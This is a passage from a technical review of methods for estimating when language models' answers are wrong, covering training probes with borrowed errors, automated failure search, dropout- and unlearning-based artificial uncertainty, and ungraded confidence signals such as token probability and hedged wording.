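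The table from Hayes and colleagues is good evidence that errors from weak models help an estimator judge weak targets, but only suggestive evidence that they help with strong ones. The full version of Pinocchio had a mean AUROC of 0.814 on thirteen unseen models, eight of which are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At least six of those eight must be among the eleven in the table. If the other five had scored the same with and without the weaker sources, these six would have accounted for the whole gain, and their average without those sources would have been about 0.51. Hayes and colleagues don't report the gain for each model, but they say it was especially large for weak targets such as Mistral 7B.

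The finished estimator works on strong models it wasn't trained on. Its average AUROC was 0.818 on the five proprietary models, compared with 0.812 on the eight open ones. On 380 answers from GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained, it scored 0.804. There is no score on these models for a version trained without the weaker sources. Someone building an estimator for a strong model could run that comparison with little effort if they had a few hundred of the model's errors.

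An estimator trained on borrowed answers can also learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of judging whether it is right. Suppose the training set has 1,000 right answers from the target model and 500 wrong ones from a weaker model. Knowing which model wrote each answer is then enough to separate right from wrong perfectly. In use, every answer comes from the target model, so the estimator will be confident in all of them, including the wrong ones. Including right answers from the weaker model, as Pinocchio's training data does, makes this shortcut less useful. A probe that reads the hidden state before the answer can't be trained on borrowed answers, because its labels have to record whether the target model itself succeeded.

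### Mistakes on questions about images

Strong models still make many errors on images, and Hayes and colleagues tested whether these errors help with text. They trained Pinocchio on a limited number of text answers, with and without the full set of image answers, and tested both versions on text questions.

| Text answers in training | AUROC, text only | AUROC, text and images |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
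| 1,000 | 0.730 | 0.789 |
| 2,500 | 0.791 | 0.815 |

Adding nearly 18,000 image answers to 1,000 text answers raised the AUROC about as much as adding 1,500 text answers did, so each added text answer was about as useful as twelve image answers. Using image answers can still be worthwhile when text errors are very expensive to collect and image benchmarks with answer keys are free.

The experiment doesn't show that the errors were responsible, because the versions with images also trained on many more examples. A comparison with 18,000 image answers that were nearly all correct would separate the two explanations. The text questions also came from benchmarks of moderate difficulty, so even the smallest training set probably contained many text errors. Hayes and colleagues didn't test whether image errors can replace text errors that are missing altogether. They also report only AUROC for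 this experiment, so the effect of image errors on calibration remains untested.

### Letting a program search for failures

A builder can search for questions that the target model gets wrong, instead of borrowing errors. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. The program, ProbeLLM, starts from benchmark questions that the target model got wrong. At each step, it either moves to a new topic or makes a small change to an earlier question. A language model writes the new question and a reference answer, using web search and Python code to check facts and calculations. The target model then answers, and another language model compares the answer with the reference.

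To decide which earlier question $v$ to build on, the program computes

$$\hat p(v) + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}} .$$

Here $\hat p(v)$ is the share of new questions derived from $v$ that the target model failed, $N(v)$ is the number of attempts from $v$, $N(u)$ is the number from its parent $u$, and $\beta$ sets the weight on exploration. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the parent has had 12 attempts. A question with six failures in ten attempts scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85, and one with a single failure in two attempts scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06. The program continues from the second question, which has a larger exploration term because it has had fewer attempts.

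ProbeLLM compared successive OpenAI models on 100 questions it generated from each of four benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 75% of them and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, failed 29%. Each question cost less than $0.10 on average, or about $0.35 per GPT-5.2 failure. This excludes any human checking, but is far less than the hundreds or thousands of dollars per error that expert-written questions can cost.

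Such checking is essential because human reviewers found only 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If the other 6.4% were spread evenly across the questions, about a sixth of GPT-5.2's apparent failures would be right answers marked wrong. For a target model that truly fails only 3% of the generated questions, about two thirds of the apparent failures would be right answers. The search can make this worse, since a wrong reference answer looks like a model failure and leads the search to more questions of the same kind.

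When Huang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to write the questions, GPT-5.2 failed 46% of them, compared with 32% of those written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three target models also failed more of Llama's questions. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama exposed more weaknesses, but Llama, as the weaker model, may instead have written faulty questions more often.

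The errors are also not representative of those users encounter. For GPT-5.2, about 116 failures formed only five clusters, compared with sixteen for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one of the five concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. An estimator trained on these failures might learn to assign low confidence to answers about spectroscopy. Because the search deliberately raised the failure rate, the builder would also have to adjust the estimator's average confidence to match the rate expected in use.

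### Asking easy questions again, or slightly differently

Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's set of easy prompts, also shows how to collect errors from simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image, and kept those that at least one of seven models failed.

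Finding failures was easier than confirming that they were valid. Of 315 families of prompts, 64 were dropped because fewer than three of four people solved the original prompt. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251, mostly for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, unreliable grading or variants that changed the task. Unusually few of the remaining errors are doubtful. A language model that reviewed the failed prompts judged only 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly right.

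The table shows what repeating each prompt adds. Its last column is an estimate of how many of the 544 prompts would get both right and wrong answers in four tries.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Prompts with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | about 17 |
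| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | about 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | about 133 |

Prompts that a model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others are especially useful for training, because the right and wrong examples share a question and differ only in the answer. Repeated sampling produces many such prompts for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, but almost none for GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes the fewest errors. Astra fails about a dozen prompts nearly every time and gets the rest right.

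Small variations work better. Among the top twelve models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In 61% to 85% of the families where a model made any error, it made errors on just one of the four prompts. So a near-copy of a question that the model answers correctly is another chance to find an error. But the particular change matters a lot. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Ordinary rewording would also produce fewer errors than these figures suggest, because Kelly and colleagues discarded every variant that no model failed.

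The tasks are closer to everyday use than hyperfine splitting, but most of the errors involve images. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. The most useful errors for a text-only estimator may be the 8% in which a model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, a model might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These answers are likely to sound confident, and an estimator that relies on how familiar a question looks will probably rate them as correct.

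Collecting these errors mainly takes human labour. Four people attempted each of the 315 original prompts at a median of 1.5 minutes per prompt, or roughly 30 hours in total, excluding the writing and the audit. Google DeepMind is now looking for more failures through a three-week public competition, which offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

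### Sampling until the model gets it wrong

A builder can also keep the existing questions and sample answers with some randomness until wrong ones appear. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use sampled answers to teach a model to state its confidence. They sample 100 or 1,000 answers to each question, group equivalent ones, and use graded data to convert each answer's frequency into a probability that it is right. They then train the model on its own answers, each followed by one of five phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". The builder chooses how many wrong answers to include per question.

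The table shows the effect on two small models. FLAN-T5 had already seen the questions during its earlier training, and Instruct-T5 had not.

| Wrong answers per question | Instruct-T5 AUROC | Instruct-T5 accuracy | FLAN-T5 AUROC | FLAN-T5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 52.9% | 0.868 | 60.9% |
| 1 | 0.737 | 48.6% | 0.876 | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.751 | 44.9% | 0.873 | 61.4% |
| 3 | 0.757 | 44.7% | 0.883 | 61.1% |

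Training Instruct-T5 on three wrong answers per question raised the AUROC by 0.034 but lowered accuracy by eight percentage points, because the model was also learning to give wrong answers. FLAN-T5's AUROC rose less, and it lost almost no accuracy. A separate estimator would avoid this loss of accuracy, since training it leaves the target model unchanged. Hager, Mueller and colleagues did not vary the number of wrong answers for the largest model in the study, which had 8 billion parameters.

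When errors are rare, collecting them takes many samples. The main experiments drew 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, or two million answers per dataset for each model. If a model gets a question right 99% of the time, 100 samples contain one wrong answer on average, and 37% of such sets contain none. At 99.9%, it takes about 1,000 samples to get one wrong answer, and questions that the model always gets right never produce one.

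These errors have the advantage of coming from the target model, in its own style. But on easy questions they are rare slips, and the model's usual answer is right. On a hard question, the usual answer may be wrong, and the model may repeat it every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra does on the prompts it fails. An estimator trained on slips could learn to distrust unusual answers and still trust a mistake that the model makes consistently. Hayes and colleagues found a related weakness in estimators that measure agreement between samples, which performed close to chance on hard questions.

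## Making a model artificially uncertain to train the estimator

Hager and colleagues propose a way to get errors from questions that the target model always answers correctly, where asking the same question many times would yield none. They damage a copy of the model until it starts to fail, train a probe on the copy's successes and failures, and use that probe on the original model. They call the copy's condition artificial uncertainty.

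### Training on a weakened copy

The builder copies the target model, weakens the copy and gives it the easy questions. For each question $i$, the builder records the copy's hidden state $h'_i$ and a label $c_i$, which is 1 if the copy's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. From there, training is the same as for any other probe. With $p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, it minimises the binary cross-entropy

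$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[c_i \log p(h'_i) + (1-c_i)\log\big(1-p(h'_i)\big)\Big] .$$

The builder then discards the copy and applies the same $w$ and $b$ to the hidden states of the original model. The original's answers don't change, and running the probe takes no more compute than before.

In the toy example of a saturated dataset, the second number in the hidden state rose when the model was guessing, but it was 0 for every training question, so the probe never learned a weight for it. Now suppose the weakened copy guesses on one question, gets it wrong and has the hidden state (1, 2). With a step size of 1 and a confidence of 0.5, training on this one error moves the second weight from 0 to −1. The probe will then give a lower score to any question that makes the original model guess.

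This works only if the damage changes the same numbers as real uncertainty. If it changed a third number that stays constant in the original model, the probe would learn to rely on a signal that is absent when it is used on that model.

### Weakening by dropout

Dropout sets a randomly chosen share $r$ of the numbers inside a network to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-r)$, which keeps their average size the same. At a rate of 0.25, for example, the numbers (2, −1, 0.5, 1) might become (2.67, −1.33, 0, 1.33). Developers originally used dropout during training to stop networks from relying too heavily on single features. Here it only adds noise, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$ times the size of the number it affects, or about 44% of that size at a rate of 0.16.

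Hager and colleagues applied dropout in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and also tried it in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. For Llama-8B's before-answer probe on GPQA, attention dropout gave a Brier score of 0.267 and MLP dropout 0.550. For the after-answer probe, the scores were much closer, at 0.227 and 0.242. Their explanation is that noise added earlier passes through more of the model's normal processing, so the result looks more like real uncertainty. But attention and MLP layers alternate throughout the network, so attention comes first only within each pair.

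Dropout may also leave its own detectable trace. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) perturbed a model's activations on one of two sentences in a prompt and asked the model which sentence it was. Llama-3.1-8B began to beat chance at a dropout rate of about 0.06, and it could still answer simple questions about the sentences at much higher dropout rates. In an October version of the study, Fornasiere and colleagues report that all eight models tested, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, located the perturbation easily.

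These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the probe experiments, because the study perturbed both kinds of layer and left the rest of the prompt intact. Still, the result suggests how artificial uncertainty could go wrong. Some random draws of the noise do more damage than others, and the copy presumably makes more errors on those. A probe could learn to recognise heavy damage, which never occurs in the original model. Neither study tests whether this happens.

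### Weakening by unlearning

Unlearning methods try to make a model forget part of what it learned, usually private data or dangerous knowledge. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $y$, each step changes the copy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] ,$$

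where $\eta$ is the step size. Normal training would subtract the second term.

Gradient ascent starts slowly and then speeds up. For a one-token answer, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.01 when the copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and 0.5 when that probability has fallen to 0.5. The penalty has no upper limit, so the builder has to stop training before the copy becomes unusable. Hager and colleagues updated all of Llama-8B's weights in 1,000 very small steps. For Gemma-12B and Phi-4, they trained only small LoRA matrices for 600 steps.

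They chose gradient ascent after comparing it with two more elaborate methods on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) starts with updates about as strong as those of gradient ascent, but they weaken as the copy's probability for the answer falls below the original's. Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states for the chosen questions towards a random direction. The comparison used 200 questions from GPQA and 200 from ARC.

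| Weakening method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.687 | 0.230 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 0.748 | 0.077 |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 0.741 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.611 | 0.266 |
| RMU | 0.679 | 0.172 |

NPO did worse than no unlearning. LoRA lost much of the calibration gain of full gradient ascent, which may have weakened the results for Gemma and Phi-4. Half of the questions in this comparison were hard, so the choice of method relied on data that someone facing this problem would not have.

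An unlearned model also differs from one that never learned the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two very small models the birth cities of invented people, made them unlearn some of the cities, and compared them with models that had never seen those people. The never-taught version of GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9, or about 1 in 8,000. After unlearning with NPO, the averages in two runs were −33 (about 1 in 200 trillion) and −36. Unlearning had suppressed the answer, while nothing in the never-taught models' training would rank it below other cities.

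Kaleem did not test plain gradient ascent and required the models to forget almost completely, whereas Hager and colleagues want only enough forgetting to create doubt. But if milder unlearning also works by suppressing knowledge, a probe trained on the unlearned copy may learn to detect suppression instead of ignorance.

### Choosing the strength without hard questions

The damage must be strong enough to cause more than a few errors in the copy, but weak enough that the copy's hidden states remain a useful guide to the original's. A builder with hard validation questions could try several strengths and keep the best. Hager and colleagues assume there are no such questions, so they train a probe at each strength, run it on 500 easy questions from SciQ and keep the one whose confidences have the highest standard deviation. For dropout, they considered rates from 0.02 to 0.20 and chose 0.16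 for Llama-8B, 0.14 for Phi-4 and 0.10 for Gemma-12B.

The rule is to prefer a large spread because an estimator that has learned only the success rate gives every answer the same confidence, so its spread is 0. A large spread shows that the probe responds to something in the questions, but not necessarily to difficulty, because random confidences would also have a large spread. The evidence for the rule is that, for Llama-8B, strengths with a larger spread on easy questions tended to give lower Brier scores on 100 GPQA questions that weren't used in the selection.

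The rule has a built-in price. If every answer is right, the Brier score is

$$\overline{(1-p)^2} = (1-\bar p)^2 + s^2 ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average confidence and $s$ its standard deviation. A probe that reports 0.99 every time scores 0.0001. One that reports 0.95 for half the answers and 0.55 for the other half has a spread of 0.2 and scores 0.1025. Picking the largest spread therefore tends to pick a probe that is underconfident on easy questions.

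The upper limit on the dropout rate matters too. As the rate rose, the Brier score on hard questions generally fell at first and then rose again. Hager and colleagues attribute the later rise to the growing distance between the copy's hidden states and the original's. They measured it for Llama-8B on GPQA, just before the answer:

| Dropout rate | Cosine similarity | Angle | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
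| 0.04 | 0.906 | 25° | 0.820 |
| 0.08 | 0.828 | 34° | 0.686 |
| 0.12 | 0.755 | 41° | 0.618 |
| 0.16 | 0.680 | 47° | 0.514 |
| 0.20 | 0.598 | 53° | 0.471 |
| 0.24 | 0.493 | 60° | 0.379 |

Both similarity measures are 1 for identical hidden states. CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares how the two models arrange the questions relative to one another, and it ignores rotations. Cosine similarity directly compares the two models' hidden states for the same question, so it is more relevant to a probe, whose weights point in a fixed direction. The table gives the angle whose cosine equals the average similarity. At the chosen rate of 0.16 this angle is about 47 degrees, so the probe is used on hidden states quite unlike those it trained on. A heavily damaged copy also answers fewer questions correctly, so the probe learns to predict a lower success rate, which could contribute to the later rise.

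Probes can still work after some movement of this kind. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took four base models' probes for recognising unsafe requests and applied them, unchanged, to later models built on those base models.

The AUC started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* studies safety rather than correctness, and an AUC would stay the same even if every confidence shifted by a similar amount.

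### Results on hard questions

The table gives Brier scores on the two hard test sets. The last column shows the scores of an estimator that always reports the model's true accuracy on each set.

| Test set | Target model (accuracy) | Probe reads | Ordinary | Unlearning | Dropout | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama-8B (24.7%) | Before | 0.719 | 0.490 | 0.267 | 0.186 |
| GPQA | Llama-8B (24.7%) | After | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.227 | 0.186 |
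| GPQA | Gemma-12B (32.3%) | Before | 0.663 | 0.605 | 0.585 | 0.219 |
| GPQA | Gemma-12B (32.3%) | After | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.531 | 0.219 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 (55.1%) | Before | 0.312 | 0.314 | 0.300 | 0.247 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 (55.1%) | After | 0.396 | 0.323 | 0.292 | 0.247 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-8B (36.6%) | Before | 0.552 | 0.376 | 0.252 | 0.232 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-8B (36.6%) | After | 0.423 | 0.281 | 0.219 | 0.232 |
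| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-12B (52.6%) | Before | 0.453 | 0.409 | 0.365 | 0.249 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-12B (52.6%) | After | 0.387 | 0.269 | 0.301 | 0.249 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 (68.0%) | Before | 0.219 | 0.225 | 0.241 | 0.218 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 (68.0%) | After | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.218 |

Dropout beat the ordinary probe in 11 of the 12 settings, and unlearning beat it in 10. The settings are not independent, since they cover only three models and two sets of questions, and a few of the differences are tiny. But the gains for Llama-8B are far too large to be sampling error. Dropout also takes less compute than unlearning, because it only requires running the copy, not training it. Hager and colleagues therefore recommend dropout for hard questions.

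Nearly all of the improvement comes from calibration. Dropout cut the ECE of Llama-8B's before-answer probe on GPQA from 0.728 to 0.275. The squared ECE fell by 0.454 and the Brier score by 0.452, so reduced overconfidence accounts for the whole gain. In all 12 settings, the changes in squared ECE and Brier score differ by at most 0.03.

Ranking didn't improve overall. With dropout, AUROC rose in six settings and fell in six, and the average fell from 0.591 to 0.586. Five of the six drops were in after-answer probes, which had ranked answers better to begin with. Unlearning raised AUROC in only four settings. Someone who mainly wants to pick out the least reliable answers on a hard set would gain little from either method, and could end up with a worse ranking.

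The remedy still worked when the original model made no errors on the training questions. The table gives Brier scores for Llama-8B's probes on the two training sets Hager and colleagues used to test the effect of removing the last errors.

| Test set | Training accuracy | Ordinary | Unlearning | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 90% | 0.542 | 0.423 | 0.395 |
| GPQA | 100% | 0.743 | 0.530 | 0.374 |
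| MMLU-Pro | 90% | 0.464 | 0.361 | 0.321 |
| MMLU-Pro | 100% | 0.622 | 0.459 | 0.309 |

Losing the last errors made the ordinary probe much worse and the unlearning probe somewhat worse, but it slightly improved the dropout probe. This is the strongest evidence for dropout, because it covers the fully saturated case. The dropout probe still scored worse here than it did for the same model in the main results, so the size of the benefit depends considerably on the details of training.

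The benefit also carried over to MATH. Llama-8B solved 33% of the problems. The Brier score of its after-answer probe improved from 0.499 to 0.363 with unlearning and 0.237 with dropout, but its AUROC worsened from 0.767 to 0.707 with unlearning and 0.687 with dropout.

### Comparison with a constant

Always reporting the true accuracy beats both methods in 10 of the 12 settings. The exceptions are the after-answer probes for Llama-8B and Phi-4 on MMLU-Pro, which beat this constant estimate by only about 0.01. The constant also beats both methods on MATH, with a score of 0.221. So on a set of only hard questions, these probes are usually less accurate than a single well-chosen number.

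The builder couldn't choose that number in practice, because finding it requires graded hard questions. A constant of 0.5 requires no data and scores 0.25, which beats dropout in 8 of the 12 settings and unlearning in 10. But the constant does very poorly on easy questions, so the case for artificial uncertainty depends on whether the probe lowers its confidence more on hard questions than on easy ones.

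The published ECEs allow a rough check. If a probe is overconfident throughout GPQA and underconfident throughout ARC-Easy, its average confidence on each is the accuracy plus or minus the ECE. For the dropout probes this gives:

| Target model | Probe reads | Average confidence, ARC-Easy | Average confidence, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Before | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Llama-8B | After | 0.73 | 0.43 |
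| Phi-4 | Before | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 | After | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-12B | Before | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-12B | After | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Llama-8B's probes are clearly less confident on the hard set. Phi-4's after-answer probe has about the same confidence on both sets, although the model gets 98% of the easier set right and 55% of the hard one. Dropout seems to have lowered that probe's confidence on both. The two remaining before-answer probes even appear more confident on GPQA. These estimates depend on the direction of the errors, but they suggest that the method taught Llama-8B's probes to recognise difficulty and largely failed to teach Phi-4's.

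A test with ambiguous questions also suggests that much of the gain comes from lower confidence in general. Hager and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions have more than one reasonable reading. The target model doesn't have to be made artificially uncertain for this test, because the probe learns to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Ambiguity creates aleatoric uncertainty, whereas the errors on GPQA come mostly from what the model doesn't know. The table gives averages over the 12 settings.

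| Training | Brier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.457 | 0.591 | 0.454 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.369 | 0.546 | 0.334 |
| Unlearning | 0.346 | 0.570 | 0.310 |
| Dropout | 0.316 | 0.586 | 0.258 |
| True accuracy of each set | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ambiguity probes beat the ordinary ones in only 8 of 12 settings and did worse in all four Phi-4 settings. On GPQA, the AUROC of Llama-8B's after-answer probe dropped from 0.685 to 0.435, so it tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. Even so, training on ambiguity achieved about three fifths of dropout's average improvement in Brier score. Evidently, a probe can improve a lot on hard questions just by being less confident, even if it has learned little about which answers are wrong.

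### The cost on easy questions

Lower confidence is a disadvantage when the model is nearly always right. On ARC-Easy, dropout worsened the Brier score in five of six settings:

| Target model (accuracy) | Probe reads | Ordinary | Unlearning | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B (92.9%) | Before | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.082 |
| Llama-8B (92.9%) | After | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Phi-4 (97.9%) | Before | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.119 |
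| Phi-4 (97.9%) | After | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-12B (97.1%) | Before | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Gemma-12B (97.1%) | After | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.026 |

Hager and colleagues point out that in every setting at least one of the two methods matched or beat the ordinary probe, but a builder without hard data has to choose one in advance. Unlearning is the safer choice on easy questions, since it did clearly worse only for Gemma's after-answer probe. Its two results for Phi-4 are somewhat doubtful because the published Brier score, AUROC and ECE are identical for both reading positions, which may be a copying error.

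Whether dropout is worth its cost depends on how many hard questions users ask. The Brier score is an average over answers, so the score on a mixture is the weighted average of the scores on its parts. Let $C$ be the amount by which dropout raises the Brier score on easy questions, and $G$ the amount by which it lowers it on hard ones. Dropout pays when the share of hard questions exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{C}{C+G} .$$

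For Llama-8B's after-answer probe, $C$ is 0.099 − 0.064 = 0.035 and $G$ on GPQA is 0.494 − 0.227 = 0.267, so the break-even share is 0.035/(0.035 + 0.267), or about 12%. For Phi-4's after-answer probe, $C$ is 0.034 and $G$ is only 0.104, so the break-even share is about 25%.

The break-even shares for the before-answer probes vary much more, from 3% for Llama-8B to 24% for Gemma and 89% for Phi-4. Gemma's after-answer probe improved on both sets, so dropout helps it at any share of hard questions. If the hard questions resemble MMLU-Pro instead of GPQA, the break-even shares for the after-answer probes rise to about 15% for Llama-8B and 37% for Phi-4.

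The next table follows Llama-8B's after-answer probe through different mixtures of ARC-Easy and GPQA. The constant is the model's overall accuracy on the mixture.

| Share of hard questions | Ordinary | Unlearning | Dropout | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.066 |
| 12% | 0.116 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| 25% | 0.172 | 0.127 | 0.131 | 0.183 |
| 50% | 0.279 | 0.192 | 0.163 | 0.242 |
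| 100% | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.227 | 0.186 |

Here the constant does worse than both methods in every mixture of easy and hard questions, because it gives every question the same score, while Llama-8B's probes partly separate easy questions from hard ones. Although dropout beats the ordinary probe, the table shows that unlearning does better than dropout until about 28% of the questions are hard. Unlearning would therefore be the better option for a model that users mostly ask easy questions, if the extra computation is acceptable.

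The break-even share uses squared errors in confidence, which count the same way wherever they occur. A builder who considers a confident wrong answer much worse than an unnecessary warning should accept dropout at a lower share. A builder whose program withholds every answer with confidence below 0.8 might reject dropout, because Llama-8B's dropout probe gives easy questions an average confidence of only about 0.73.

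### How far the results reach

The three models tested still fail many existing questions, so the experiments only simulate a shortage of hard training data. Nobody knows whether noise that makes an 8-billion-parameter model fail science questions would produce equally useful errors in a frontier model. A stronger model might need so much noise before it fails that its hidden states no longer resemble the original's. All the hard test questions were multiple choice except those from MATH, which Hager and colleagues tried with one model and one reading position.

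The method also requires access to the model's internals, both to add the noise or change the weights and to read the hidden states. Developers and anyone using an open-weight model have that access, but a customer who can only send prompts to a proprietary model does not. No independent replication or follow-up appears to have come out by early December 2026. Until one does, a builder should treat the dropout rate and the break-even shares as starting points and check them on whatever hard questions are available.

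## Using confidence signals that need no graded errors, and correcting them with a small sample

Some confidence signals aren't trained on graded answers, so a shortage of errors can't push them towards 1 as it does a probe's output. The main ones are the probability of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model states, and the agreement among repeated answers. They can still be overconfident for other reasons, so a builder who wants accurate probabilities has to grade some answers. But adjusting a single score takes far fewer graded answers than training a probe with thousands of weights.

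### Token probability

In ProbeDrift, their test of probes on increasingly unfamiliar data, Stacey and colleagues also scored the probability that the target model assigns to its whole answer. They used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), on which a random order scores 0 and the ideal order 1. With $A$ as the area under the curve of average quality as a program discards answers,

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{signal}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}} .$$

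If random discarding gives an area of 0.60, the ideal order 0.90 and the signal 0.77, the signal's score is (0.77 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or about 0.57. Token probability also scored 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B on short answers, which means it achieved 57% of the possible gain over a random order. For Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.64.

Confidence scores such as token probability don't depend on any training data, so they stay the same when that data changes. Under the four kinds of shift, only one trained method beat token probability on short answers, and only for Llama. That method, which used token probability as one of its inputs, scored 0.59 after training on a mixture of other datasets.

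On long answers, token probability scored −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma, no better than a random order. The long answers averaged 37 words and the short ones two. Longer answers can be worded in many more ways, which lowers the product of their token probabilities. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean instead, but this can hide a single doubtful word. If 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the token that names the year has 0.30, the product is 0.25 and the geometric mean is 0.93. Stacey and colleagues tried several other ungraded signals on long answers, and none did much better than chance. Their automatic grades were also less reliable for long answers, although probes trained on the same dataset reached 0.32.

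Token probability also fails on hard reasoning. On 700 difficult questions, of which Llama-3.1-8B answered 21% correctly, Hayes and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.521 for the product of token probabilities and 0.413 for the average log-probability.

Even when the answer is a single letter, a model's later training can make its answer probabilities unreliable as a confidence signal. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained only to predict text with versions also trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned versions usually put nearly all the probability on one option, whether or not it was correct. Some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, did this less, perhaps because they consider several options before choosing one.

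### Confidence in numbers and in words

A model can state its confidence as a number or through its choice of words. A second model can read the answer and convert phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" into a score from 0 to 1. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared both signals with token probability for 80 models on MMLU-Pro. A single prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and hedged wording where appropriate, so all three signals came from the same response.

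| Model (accuracy) | AUROC: tokens | AUROC: number | AUROC: wording | ECE: tokens | ECE: number | ECE: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.755 | 0.366 | 0.361 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-32B (69.7%) | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4.1 (79.1%) | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning (88.0%) | 0.761 | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

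Averaged over all 80 models, wording did about 10% better than the next-best signal on both measures. Part of its advantage with small models comes from badly formed answers, which are often wrong and which the second model tends to score as uncertain. The study dropped 17% of responses because a program couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them, and it tested how well the second model interprets hedges only on a small scale. The token probabilities covered the whole response, including the explanation, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

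On MMLU-Pro, the ordinary after-answer probe that Hager and colleagues trained on easy questions for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.741 and an average confidence of about 0.82. Hedged wording has an AUROC of 0.755 and an average confidence of about 0.78. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different subjects and prompts, so the small differences mean little. Still, hedged wording seems to rank answers about as well as such a probe without any graded data, though it is nearly as overconfident.

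Müller and colleagues were more negative about stated numbers. In 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions from up to 20 open models, they found that the models mostly reused a few high values. For instruction-tuned models without reasoning, these values were not meaningfully related to correctness. P(True), which compares the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" when shown its own answer, was often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. The more favourable results in the table come mainly from larger or reasoning models, and Müller and colleagues also found some improvement with reasoning, especially in OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

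Testing only on an easy set can make this overconfidence look like good calibration. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied models that decide which of two responses is better. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench but only 0.007 on the easier RewardBench. A probe trained on other judgments had a lower ECE on JudgeBench (0.135) than on RewardBench (0.190), where it was underconfident.

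### Agreement among repeated answers

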